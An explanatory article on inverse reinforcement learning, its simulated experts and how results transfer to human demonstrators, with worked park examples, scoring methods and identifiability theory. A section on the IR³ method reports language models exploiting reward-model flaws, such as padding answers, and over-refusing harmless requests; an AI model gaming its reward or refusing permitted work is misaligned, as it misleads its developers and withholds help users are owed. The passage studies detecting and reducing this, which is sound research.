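# Simulated Environments in Inverse Reinforcement Learning Research and Transfer to Human Experts

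## Inverse reinforcement learning and its simulated experts

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what someone is trying to achieve from how they behave. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down a reward, which is a numerical statement of the goal, and a computer searches for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. IRL instead starts from the behaviour and solves for the reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally introduced the problem in 2000. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces a close relative of it to economists of the 1980s, who wanted to predict how people would respond to untried policies.

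IRL is appealing because rewards for real tasks are hard to write by hand. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a busy motorway. A designer has to reward the car for matching the speed of the traffic and for keeping a safe gap in front and behind, and has to balance these goals against each other. Recordings of human drivers already contain that balance. Researchers have since applied IRL to helicopter pilots, taxi drivers and pedestrians. Yet in many of the experiments that establish whether an IRL method works, a computer program supplies the demonstrations inside a simulator, and it is far from obvious that success there carries over to people.

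### A walk across a park

In a simple example, a park has four places: a gate, a bridge, a fork in the path and a kiosk. A walker at the gate wants to reach the kiosk. She can go first to the bridge, which has one path onward, or to the fork, which has two equally long paths onward. There is a puddle just before the bridge.

Each place is a *state*, and each choice of path is an *action*. The *dynamics* give the probability that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. In this park every step succeeds, but on an icy day the walker might slip and stay where she was one time in ten. The *reward function* assigns a number to each state and action, and the number may also depend on the next state. Say it is −1 for every step, a further −2 for the puddle and +10 for arriving at the kiosk. A *discount factor* γ, here 0.9, shrinks later rewards, and the discounted sum of rewards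 over a walk is its *return*. The states, actions, dynamics, reward function and discount factor together form a *Markov decision process*. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states and actions, such as "gate, towards the fork; fork, by the north path; kiosk".

The quantity $Q^*(s,a)$ is the best return the walker can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The last step to the kiosk is worth −1 + 10 = 9, so going by the fork is worth −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1 and going by the bridge is worth −3 + 0.9 × 9 = 5.1.

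### Three models of how a reward produces behaviour

Any method that infers a reward from behaviour must assume how the reward produced that behaviour. This assumption is called the *behavioural model*. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe three behavioural models as standard because most IRL algorithms use one of them.

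Under the *optimal* model the demonstrator's policy earns the highest expected return there is:

$$\pi \in \arg\max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

Our walker then always goes by the fork. One recorded bridge crossing contradicts the model unless the two routes have exactly the same value.

The *Boltzmann-rational* model allows for mistakes and makes costly ones rarer:

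$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\big)}$$

The parameter β sets how reliably she picks the better action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches the optimal policy. With β = 1 she goes by the fork 88% of the time.

The *maximum causal entropy* model changes the thing she maximises. On top of the reward she receives a bonus for keeping her choices random:

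$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})+\alpha H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big]$$

Here $H$ is Shannon entropy, which is largest when all actions are equally likely, and α is the weight of the bonus. The best policy for this objective has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann one, $\pi(a\mid s)\propto\exp(Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a)/\alpha)$, but with a "soft" value that counts the future randomness too:

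$$Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\alpha\log\sum_{a'}\exp\big(Q^{\text{soft}}(s',a')/\alpha\big)\Big]$$

With α = 1, the walker takes the route through the fork 93% of the time. The extra five percentage points arise because having two good paths beyond the fork, rather than one, adds 0.9 × log 2, or about 0.6, to the soft value of going there.

These formulas look similar but make different assumptions about why people are inconsistent. The Boltzmann walker plans perfectly but makes mistakes when choosing, and unlike the maximum-entropy walker, she doesn't allow for the mistakes she will make later. Skalse and Abate illustrate planning for mistakes with a traveller who takes a direct train over a slightly faster route with several connections, because missing a connection would outweigh the time saved. Rawat and Rust add an economist's reading, in which the person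 makes no mistakes and only looks random because the observer can't see everything she sees. The main practical attraction, which Gleave and Toyer (2022) emphasise in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is that the maximum-entropy model gives some probability to any set of demonstrations, however imperfect, so a stray bridge crossing no longer breaks the inference.

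The same reward has now produced three different policies, so the reward an observer infers depends on which model of the expert they assume. An observer who sees 93% and wrongly assumes the Boltzmann model will estimate the puddle's penalty at 2.6, when it is really 2.

### The standard experiment

Experimenters first choose a reward to treat as the true one. They compute a policy for it, exactly in a small task like the park and by reinforcement learning in a larger one. This policy is the *simulated expert*. They run it in the environment, record the demonstrations, and give these to an IRL method without revealing the reward. Then they compare the reward the method infers with the one they chose.

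Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that most methods alternate between two updates within the IRL step. These methods adjust the reward, then adjust a policy to do well on it, and repeat until neither changes. According to Rawat and Rust, for the maximum-entropy model with a reward built from weighted features, the reward update is the difference between how much of each feature the demonstrations contain and how much the current reward predicts.

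Suppose the penalty for each step and the reward at the kiosk are given, and the method has to infer only the puddle's weight. It starts with a weight of zero. With that reward, a maximum-entropy walker would cross the puddle on 35% of walks, but the puddle is crossed in only 7% of the demonstrations. The method therefore lowers the weight, recomputes the policy, and compares the percentages again. They match when the weight reaches −2, and the experiment has succeeded.

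The inference is this accurate only with plenty of data. In 100 recorded walks, there could easily be 4 or 10 crossings instead of 7, and the inferred penalty for the puddle would then be 2.6 or 1.6.

### Two ways of scoring the result

One way to compare the recovered reward with the true one is to measure the distance between them, but plain subtraction doesn't work. Arora and Doshi point out that doubling every reward, or adding a constant to it, leaves the optimal policy unchanged, while changing a few state-action pairs can alter behaviour a great deal. Some harmless changes are subtler. If the walker gains 4.5 for reaching the bridge or the fork and loses 5 for leaving it, the two cancel exactly after discounting. This is an example of *potential shaping*, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for any function Φ of the state.

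Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, built a distance that ignores all of these changes. They named it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first puts each reward into a standard form in which any shaping cancels out:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where ρ is the correlation between the two standardised rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions. It is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

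Gleave and colleagues also proved that the return lost by optimising the wrong reward is at most $16K\lVert R\rVert_2/(1-\gamma)$ times the EPIC distance, where $K$ grows as the chosen transitions cover less of what the optimal policies do. This holds even in environments where nobody has tried the reward. But at γ = 0.9 the multiplier is at least 160 times the size of the reward, so the bound is informative only when the distance is tiny. The case for using EPIC in practice rests more on their experiments, where it predicted how well policies would train. Another problem is that EPIC compares rewards partly on transitions that could never happen. Wulfe and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, proposed a variant that uses only roughly feasible transitions, but they gave no matching proof about lost return.

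The older and more common approach is retraining, or the "rollout method". The experimenter freezes the recovered reward, trains a policy on it, and measures how much of the true reward that policy earns. Arora and Doshi favour a score of this kind, the *inverse learning error*, which is the difference in true value between the expert's policy and the new one. They prefer it to counting matching actions because one wrong action in a crucial state can ruin a task while barely lowering the count.

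Retraining can mislead, since a good reward will look bad if the training fails. It can also make a bad reward look good, as Gleave and colleagues show with an example of three states. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, then C, then B. As long as the agent can reach A, it goes there and passes the test. If A is blocked, it goes to C, the user's least favourite state.

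The results also depend on which policy the experimenter scores. The IRL loop produces a policy as it learns the reward, but that policy's performance may not show how well the reward would train a new one. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a related technique that learns rewards from comparisons between pairs of behaviours, using synthetic comparisons and a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. McKinney and colleagues trained new policies from scratch on each frozen reward, 50 for every setting. The longer the original policy had trained between rounds of data collection, the better it ran and the worse the new policies did. They hypothesise that the data came to consist almost entirely of good running, so a reward fitted to it gave poor guidance to an untrained policy. Expert demonstrations also consist almost entirely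 of good behaviour, so the problem plausibly extends to IRL, although the paper cites one IRL method whose rewards did train new policies to expert level.

### Copying the expert without finding the reward

These scoring problems stem from the distinction between *imitation*, reproducing the expert's behaviour, and *reward recovery*, finding something close to the expert's own reward. Imitation doesn't need a reward. *Behaviour cloning*, for example, learns which action the expert takes in each state, as a classifier learns which label goes with each photograph.

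IRL methods can also end up imitating and no more. Gammelli and colleagues set out the argument for one early family, *apprenticeship learning*. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights $w$ of length at most 1, and let $\mu(\pi)$ be the discounted total of each feature that policy π accumulates. Then

$$|V^{\pi}-V^{\pi_E}|=|w^\top\mu(\pi)-w^\top\mu(\pi_E)|\le\lVert\mu(\pi)-\mu(\pi_E)\rVert_2$$

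where $V$ is the expected return and $\pi_E$ the expert's policy. Any policy that matches the expert's feature totals does about as well as the expert, *whatever* weights the method used to get there. This is good news for anyone who wants a competent robot in the same environment. It also means that expert-level performance is weak evidence about the reward.

Rawat and Rust give an extreme example, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of its probability under the observed policy. In the park, heading for the fork earns −0.07 and heading for the bridge earns −2.69. A maximum-entropy walker with this reward (and α = 1) reproduces the demonstrations perfectly, although the reward contains nothing about puddles or kiosks. Suppose both paths beyond the fork are then closed, so that anyone who tries them ends up back at the gate. With the true reward, the walker switches to the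 bridge about 90% of the time. With the logarithmic reward, she still heads for the fork on 93% of her attempts, because that reward reproduces the old policy under any dynamics.

How much this matters depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate accept a wrong reward if it helps a machine copy a task, but insist on a faithful one when the aim is to learn what a person wants. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, add the case of new environments, where the old policy may fail and only the reward can be used to work out what to do instead. This is difficult because even perfect knowledge of the expert's policy leaves many rewards consistent with it.

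### Why the experts are simulated

The strongest reason for using simulated experts is that a human expert's true reward is hidden. Measuring a learned reward's distance from the true reward and testing a policy retrained on the learned reward both require a true reward for comparison, and Gleave and colleagues note that one is rarely available outside benchmarks. For example, researchers cannot directly observe how a taxi driver weighs minutes against tolls. The closest substitute they suggest is a proxy reward, trained on a large human data set and then treated as the truth, but this leaves open whether the proxy itself is correct.

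Simulated experts are also convenient. They need only computing time and can repeat a walk a million times, so experimenters can separate a method's errors from the effects of a small sample. Experimenters can also vary one source of difficulty at a time, such as the number of states, the noise in the expert's behavior or the dynamics. Demonstrating a task to a robot can be slow and expensive, but Gleave and Toyer observe that carmakers can collect driving data cheaply from their own customers, and Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that used 110 million trips. Such examples weaken the argument for simulation based on cost alone, but the drivers' true reward functions are unknown, so researchers can't check inferred rewards against them.

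A simulated expert behaves as its programmer decided. If it follows the same behavioural model that the IRL method assumes, the experiment can't show whether people follow that model. Skalse and Abate cite evidence that human data differ observably from data synthesised in this way.

Transfer therefore has to cross two gaps, one from simulated to human demonstrators and one from the test environment to the place of use. The second can arise within a single project. Lazzati and Metelli mention the common practice of collecting demonstrations in a simulator for a machine that will work in the real world, under different dynamics and tighter constraints. The table sorts studies by who demonstrates and where.

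| | Simulated environment | Real environment |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated demonstrator | Tests whether a method finds a known reward when the expert follows a known rule, and whether that reward survives a change of dynamics in the simulator. Gives no direct evidence about people. | An existing controller with a known reward operates a real machine. Tests whether sensor noise and imperfectly known dynamics upset the method, with human error kept out. |
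| Human demonstrator | Tests whether people's choices fit the behavioural model, under dynamics the experimenter knows and can change. The experimenter can set a score, but people may care about other things too. | Tests whether the reward predicts or improves behaviour where it matters. No true reward exists to check against, so unseen behaviour and practical outcomes have to stand in for one. |

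## Benchmark experiments with trained experts

Experiments with a simulated expert in a simulated environment mostly use three kinds of task. In locomotion tasks, a jointed robot in a physics simulator has to walk or run without falling over. In manipulation tasks, a simulated arm or hand opens a door or hammers in a nail. In gridworlds, an agent moves from square to square, collecting some things and avoiding others. Each environment comes with a reward written by its designers, and experimenters treat this as the true reward.

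*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks of the first two kinds. It studied *adversarial imitation learning*, in which a classifier, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and the learner trains to fool it. The discriminator's output serves as the learned reward. For the locomotion tasks, the expert was a policy trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm that maximises reward plus an entropy bonus. Each method received 11 demonstrations, thinned to every 20th step to make the problem harder. The study scored the learner by the environment's own reward, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 1.

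This kind of score measures imitation and may not reflect reward recovery at all. *Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL) adds two components to the discriminator so that the learned reward will transfer to new dynamics. In these experiments, one component made little difference to the score and the other lowered it, so anyone choosing by score would drop both, although Orsini and colleagues point out that the components serve a different purpose.

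The benchmark also assumes that the expert has one fixed reward, chooses actions based only on the current state, and has no information beyond what the simulator provides. A trained policy meets these assumptions, but people may remember what happened a minute ago, change their minds, or stop to think.

### Recovering one's own assumption

Under the Boltzmann-rational model, the odds between two actions reveal the difference in their values:

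$$\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\beta\,\big(Q(A)-Q(B)\big)$$

Suppose an experimenter programs an expert that values A one unit above B in a single-step choice. Under a Boltzmann choice rule with β = 1, the expert picks A 73% of the time. The IRL method inverts the same rule, calculating the log-odds of the expert's choices, and recovers the one-unit difference exactly.

The recovery is perfect, but it would also be perfect with a less plausible model of behaviour. If the expert chose each option with probability proportional to the square of its value, and the method took square roots of those probabilities, the method would recover the ratio of the values exactly. When the expert and the method share a behavioural model, the experiment tests only whether the method inverts that model correctly.

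A person with the same preference might spend 60% of the recorded steps pausing to think, a kind of idling that Orsini and colleagues mention as a typical difference between human and synthetic demonstrations. The remaining 40% of steps split in the old proportions, so A gets 29% and B gets 11%. If waiting counts as a third action, its value under the formula is log(0.60/0.292) = 0.72 above A and 1.72 above B. A machine that maximised this reward would do nothing. Recording the person for longer wouldn't help, because the estimate would converge on the same wrong values.

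The inferred gap between A and B is still exactly 1, so the formula handles that part correctly. It fails on the pauses because it treats every frequent action as having a high value. Deleting the pauses would work here, but it is safe only if the experimenter already knows what they mean. A driver stopped at a junction may be thinking or may be giving way, and if the driver is giving way, the reward should favour waiting.

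A method from September 2026 makes this ambiguity explicit. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, assume that the expert's policy has the form

$$\pi_E(a\mid s)\propto\mu(a\mid s)\,\exp\big(Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a)/\alpha\big)$$

where μ is a *reference policy*, meaning what the expert would do if every action were equally valuable. Their method fits a generative model to the expert's actions and measures how the log-probability changes as the action changes. After subtracting the part due to μ, it treats what is left as the slope of the soft value. The slope leaves an unknown constant in each state, which a second stage estimates, mainly by looking for values that fit together from one step to the next. The last stage takes the value of each action, subtracts the discounted value of the state that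 follows, and keeps the remainder as the reward. The first step depends on the expert being optimal for the maximum-entropy objective, and Chen and colleagues state this as a condition.

With a uniform μ and α = 1, the pausing person again seems to prefer waiting. If μ instead assigns a probability of 60% to waiting and 20% each to A and B, then A ranks highest for the same recordings, 0.38 above waiting, and waiting ranks 0.62 above B. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that demonstrations alone do not generally separate an unknown reference policy from the reward.

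The choice of μ also mattered in their experiments. On a simulated swimming robot, a uniform μ led to a return of 285 and a Gaussian one to 208, compared with the expert's 316. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the Gaussian μ did better, with a return of 3,868 compared with 3,414 for the uniform one. They used SAC experts for this comparison because they knew how those experts generated their actions. They said they could not verify this for their robot-manipulation recordings. There is also no way to look up a human expert's reference policy.

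Benchmarks differ in how closely the trained expert matches the IRL method's assumptions. SAC trains for almost the same objective that maximum-entropy IRL assumes, so a SAC expert is close to ideal for such a method. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns to take the single best action, with no entropy bonus, so a method that recovers the reward from a DQN expert has handled some misspecification. But both experts pursue the reward competently, so this success is little evidence that the method can handle an expert who hesitates, forgets or holds false beliefs.

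### How an environment can give away the answer

A second problem lies in the environment. Many locomotion episodes end as soon as the robot falls, so the agent can learn from episode length what experimenters think it learned from the demonstrations.

Let $D$ be the discriminator's probability that a step came from the expert. Researchers have turned $D$ into a reward in several ways, and the formulas differ in sign. Suppose the discriminator has learned nothing and gives $D=0.5$ at every step. Without discounting, the totals for a robot that falls after 50 steps and one that stays up for 1,000 are:

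| Learned reward | Possible sign | Per step at D = 0.5 | Falls after 50 steps | Stays up for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | Always positive | 0.69 | 35 | 693 |
| log D | Always negative | −0.69 | −35 | −693 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the first formula, the robot learns to stay upright from a reward that contains no information about the expert. It would learn the same thing if the demonstrations showed a robot falling over. With the second formula, the robot learns to fall over as soon as possible. A discriminator that has learned something adds information about the expert, but the first formula still encourages longer episodes and the second still encourages shorter ones.

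Orsini and colleagues tested how much this matters. In five of their ten tasks, failure ended the episode early and longer episodes went with better behaviour. Four were locomotion tasks, and in the fifth a simulated hand had to turn a pen without dropping it. They ran the tasks with and without an *absorbing state*, which the robot enters when an episode would otherwise end and then never leaves. The discriminator scores this state like any other, so rewards continue after a fall. In the example above, the fallen robot would keep collecting 0.69 per step and would gain nothing by standing.

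The always-positive reward performed much better than the others on these tasks without the absorbing state, but this advantage disappeared when the absorbing state was added. Orsini and colleagues concluded that the sign of the reward, rather than imitation of the expert, had driven much of the learning. This is strong evidence of a leak, because the environments and demonstrations stayed the same and only the treatment of episode endings changed.

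A more direct remedy is to build environments where every episode has the same length, so that any constant reward gives all policies the same total. The locomotion tasks in *seals*, a suite of rebuilt benchmark environments, work this way.

Knowledge of the true reward can also influence tuning. The method of Chen and colleagues requires the expert's action to beat nearby actions by a chosen margin. In the smallest of three mazes, policies trained on the recovered reward reached the goal 98% of the time with a margin of 1, but only 57% of the time with 0.5 and 61% with 2. The success rate makes the margin easy to choose, but the experimenters can measure it only because they know where the maze's goal is. With recordings of a person and no agreed measure of success, they would have to choose the margin in some other way, and a poor choice could affect performance more than the choice between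 competing methods.

### Who demonstrates in recent papers

In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey that includes IRL, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) report that researchers test most approaches in "bespoke environments designed to showcase specific strengths" and that many methods still rely heavily on the expert being optimal. Four papers from 2025 and 2026 illustrate current practice in more detail but are too few to show how common each choice is.

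*Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja and colleagues, March 2025) acknowledges the problem most clearly. Its method infers a separate reward for each of several agents that partly cooperate and partly compete. For each agent, it averages over what the others are likely to do, which reduces the task to a single-agent one, and then assumes that the agent is Boltzmann-rational about these averaged values.

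The experiments used three simulators. In Gems, a gridworld, two agents collect gems of their own colour and must work together to pick up the purple ones, which are worth more. In Overcooked, two cooks make soup. In the third, four cars negotiate a junction. The experts in all three were trained with reinforcement learning. At the junction, the learned policies had an average return of 1.71, almost matching the experts' 1.72, but in Overcooked they reached only 13.2, compared with 24.3 for the experts.

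Haynam and colleagues also compared the inferred rewards directly with the true ones, and reported errors 3 to 300 times smaller than those of earlier methods. They measured error as the mean squared difference, so some of the earlier methods' errors may be harmless rescaling or shaping of the reward. The experts in Gems learned from the game's score plus an extra reward for approaching purple gems.

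In their conclusion, Haynam and colleagues name their use of simulated experts as a limitation, because human biases may not fit even a generalised Boltzmann policy. They suggest modelling those biases in future work. The caveat is right, but it applies more to the reward-recovery result than to the others, because a system that only has to drive like the simulated cars doesn't need a theory of human error.

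In *ARM-IRL*, Sahu, Venkataramanan and Macwan (2025) aim to learn a measure of an electricity grid's resilience from the decisions of its operators, who may balance reliability, security and the environment in proportions that nobody has written down. They had no access to operators, so they used algorithms in place of human experts. For a communications network under attack, a rule finds the compromised routers, looks for paths around them and picks the next router with the lowest rate of lost data. For restoring power after a line failure, a search procedure chooses the switches.

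These experts follow a procedure, whereas the ones above were trained on a reward. There is no hidden operator's reward to recover, so the resulting "resilience metric" can only reflect the rules. Sahu and colleagues list obtaining expert demonstrations as a challenge and suggest using a utility's historical records or asking operators directly. They also say their rules may not be optimal when the communications and power problems are combined.

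Their main score is the number of steps needed to reach the goal. AIRL did well and beat the expert on the combined problem. But episodes here end on success, so the leak can work in the opposite direction. A reward that is negative at every step encourages fast finishes whatever the expert did, and a short average episode doesn't rule out such a reward.

*Hybrid-AIRL* (Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) used demonstrations from trained policies for six standard control tasks. For two-player poker, it used more than a million state-action pairs from records of online games between people. The method adds a term to AIRL that directly encourages copying the expert's actions. It can also use the true reward at each demonstrated step, which a simulator readily provides, but the poker experiments did not use this reward.

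Plain AIRL eventually learned effective policies on the control tasks but did badly in poker. A new agent trained on its inferred reward lost 693 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand to an agent trained on the game's payoff. An agent trained on the hybrid method's reward won 96 thousandths per hand, and professionals consider 50 a sizeable margin.

Poker differs from the control tasks in too many other ways to attribute AIRL's collapse to the human players. Opponents' cards are hidden, luck matters a great deal, and rewards arrive only at the end of a hand. The records also leave out folds, since players who fold don't show their cards. Among their limitations, Silue and colleagues list the missing folds, the hidden information, and the lack of any guarantee that the rewards transfer, but not the use of trained experts in the other six tasks.

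Chen and colleagues took most of their demonstrations from public collections. They say where each set came from, but not which sets people recorded. The set for the pen task is labelled "expert", which in that collection means a trained policy, as Orsini and colleagues explain. The reward results are good by the usual standards, with an average correlation of 0.77 between recovered and true rewards, against 0.69 for the next best method. The limitations Chen and colleagues give concern the number of demonstrations and the type of generative model, but not the type of demonstrator, even though the derivation requires an optimal one.

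### The case for testing on trained experts

Despite these limits, the tests are useful. If a method can't recover a known reward from plenty of data produced by an expert that satisfies its assumptions, there is little reason to trust it with people. Tests with trained experts take little effort and do reveal such failures.

One of the control tasks in Silue and colleagues is MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb out of a valley. The reward AIRL inferred favoured pushing right in much of the state space and nowhere favoured leaving the engine off. New agents trained on it never learned to rock. Because the state is just a position and a speed, Silue and colleagues could plot the preferred action in every state and see what had gone wrong. A similar failure with the poker records would have been harder to diagnose, because it could have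 come from the algorithm, the missing folds or the players.

Researchers can also use trained experts to test how much data a method needs. Haynam and colleagues varied the amount from 500 to 70,000 steps, and Chen and colleagues cut theirs to half and then a quarter. In a simulator, the method can select the environments where the expert's behaviour will be most informative.

Failure on a trained expert is strong evidence against a method, but success mostly shows that the mathematics and the code work. Success also doesn't settle which of two methods to use on human data, since Orsini and colleagues found that some design choices ranked differently when people supplied the demonstrations.

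### When a trained policy is the real subject

Sometimes the expert in the final application is a program. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe replacing a slow planning algorithm with a neural network that imitates it and runs much faster. In that case, the demonstrations come from the actual expert rather than a substitute for a human.

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, February 2026), a more interesting case for reward recovery, infers the rewards behind language models. Developers often tune these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to score highly while staying close to its starting point. The reward model is often secret or hard to interpret, and the language model may learn to exploit its flaws, which is known as *reward hacking*. For example,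 it may pad its answers because longer ones score better.

If $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi_E$ the tuned one and α the weight of the penalty for straying, the best possible result of this training is

$$\pi_E(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(R(x,y)/\alpha\big)$$

for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and computing it would mean summing over every possible answer. Beigi and colleagues avoid this by comparing answers to the same prompt. They take one answer from the tuned model and four from the starting model, and train a scoring network to pick out the tuned model's answer. $Z(x)$ is the same for all five, so it cancels, and the network's score becomes an estimate of the reward.

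To check the method, they tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on each of five known reward models, whose rewards they treated as the true ones. The rank correlation between recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. They then tuned a fresh copy of the starting model on each recovered reward. GPT-4, acting as judge, chose the new model's answers over those of the original tuned model 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference.

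The equation has the same form as Chen and colleagues' equation, but it is much easier to defend here. It follows from the training objective and requires no guess about psychology, although real training only approximates the optimum. The reference policy is also known, because it is the starting model. The test subjects are of the same kind as the intended subjects, so the gap between simulated and human demonstrators doesn't arise. The remaining gaps are between these five reward models and undisclosed ones, and between a 7-billion-parameter model and much larger systems.

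Beigi and colleagues accept that several rewards could explain the same change in behaviour, and look only for one that explains it well enough to guide repairs. They split the recovered reward into features and looked for those that were unusually active in hacked answers. Penalising these features during further training cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 known examples of hacking, so it may miss kinds that nobody has noticed. It also recovers the reward that shaped the language model, and that reward may poorly reflect what the human raters wanted.

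## Theory and simulations on varied environments

More than one reward can explain demonstrations from a single environment, even if the expert follows the assumed behavioural model exactly and the data is unlimited. A better algorithm or more data from the same environment therefore won't resolve the ambiguity. Observing the same expert under different dynamics narrows down the possible rewards, and theorists have worked out how different those dynamics need to be. The experts in this work are all computed and adapt perfectly to every new environment.

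### What one environment leaves open

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, settled the question for maximum-entropy experts. Suppose an observer knows the expert's policy π exactly. With the entropy weight α set to 1, the reward

$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$$

fits that policy for *any* function $v$ of the state, and every reward that fits has this form. The log-probability of an action is its soft value minus the soft value of the state, and the soft value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. The policy gives the observer the total but not the split. Whatever numbers the observer picks for the future, the formula supplies immediate rewards to match.

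With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy gives only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, which leaves $n$ degrees of freedom. The logarithmic reward from the park example, which reproduced the walker's habits without including puddles or kiosks, is the case where $v$ is zero everywhere.

Replacing one $v$ with another adds a term of the form $w(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[w(s')]$, which is potential shaping with $\Phi=-w$. In the original version, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999, the added term depends on the state the agent actually reaches, and it leaves the optimal policy unchanged in every environment. The term here is an average over the states the agent might reach, calculated with one environment's transition probabilities, so it is guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged only in that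 environment.

Suppose a park has two benches, one in the sun and one in the shade. Each minute the walker chooses to stay or switch. She gets a reward of 1 for each minute she starts in the sun and 0 for each she starts in the shade, with γ = 0.9 and α = 1. In environment 1, switching always works. Starting the next minute in the sun is worth 0.9 more than starting it in the shade, so she picks the sun 71% of the time from either bench.

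Now take $w$ = 0 for the sun and −10 for the shade. This produces a decoy reward:

| | Stay in the sun | Leave the sun | Stay in the shade | Leave the shade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Decoy reward | 1 | 10 | −1 | −10 |

Under the decoy reward, a walker earns 10 once when she leaves the sun, then loses 1 for each minute she stays in the shade and 10 when she goes back. In environment 1 these gains and losses balance, so she also picks the sun exactly 71% of the time, even though the decoy looks like the reward of someone who loves leaving it.

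In environment 2, the other bench is taken half the time, and the walker then has to return to where she was. With the true reward, she tries for the sun 69% of the time. With the decoy, she is indifferent and tries 50% of the time, because the decoy gives 10 for trying to leave the sun whether or not she succeeds. A decoy that gave the 10 only on arrival would have been harmless in both environments. Every attempt in environment 1 succeeded, so the recordings fit both versions equally well.

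### What a second environment adds

Suppose the observer now sees the walker's exact policy in both environments, and two different rewards fit both. Their difference must be a shaping term in environment 1, for some function $w$, and also a shaping term in environment 2, for some function $u$. For the four combinations of bench and action, this gives:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{stay in the sun:}\quad & 0.1\,w_{\text{sun}}=0.1\,u_{\text{sun}}\\
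\text{stay in the shade:}\quad & 0.1\,w_{\text{shade}}=0.1\,u_{\text{shade}}\\
\text{leave the sun:}\quad & w_{\text{sun}}-0.9\,w_{\text{shade}}=0.55\,u_{\text{sun}}-0.45\,u_{\text{shade}}\\
\text{leave the shade:}\quad & w_{\text{shade}}-0.9\,w_{\text{sun}}=0.55\,u_{\text{shade}}-0.45\,u_{\text{sun}}
\end{aligned}$$

The first two lines imply that $u$ and $w$ are the same function. The third and fourth then both reduce to $w_{\text{sun}}=w_{\text{shade}}$. This rules out the decoy, because the two rewards can differ only by a constant, which never affects a choice.

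Cao and colleagues proved this for any pair of environments in which equations like these have no other solution. Their theorem also allows for cases where no reward fits both policies, so researchers can use a second environment to detect a wrong behavioural model. With only one environment, the formula always produces a reward that fits.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition into one that a computer can check. Let $T^i_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$. The two environments determine the reward up to a constant if and only if

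$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2n-1$$

where $n$ is again the number of states. The full rank would be $2n$, and the missing 1 is the constant. For the benches, the matrix is four by four and has rank 3, as required.

The environments can also share the same dynamics and differ only in the discount factor. Observing two walkers with the same tastes but different patience would identify the reward for the benches. Rolland and colleagues give a separate rank condition for this case, which also covers the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. Under that assumption, Environment 1 is enough, because the decoy gives different rewards for staying in the sun and leaving it. The transfer argument for AIRL also relies on state-only rewards, and Cao and colleagues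 state its conditions more precisely. But this is an assumption about the demonstrator, and it fails for a walker who dislikes the act of getting up.

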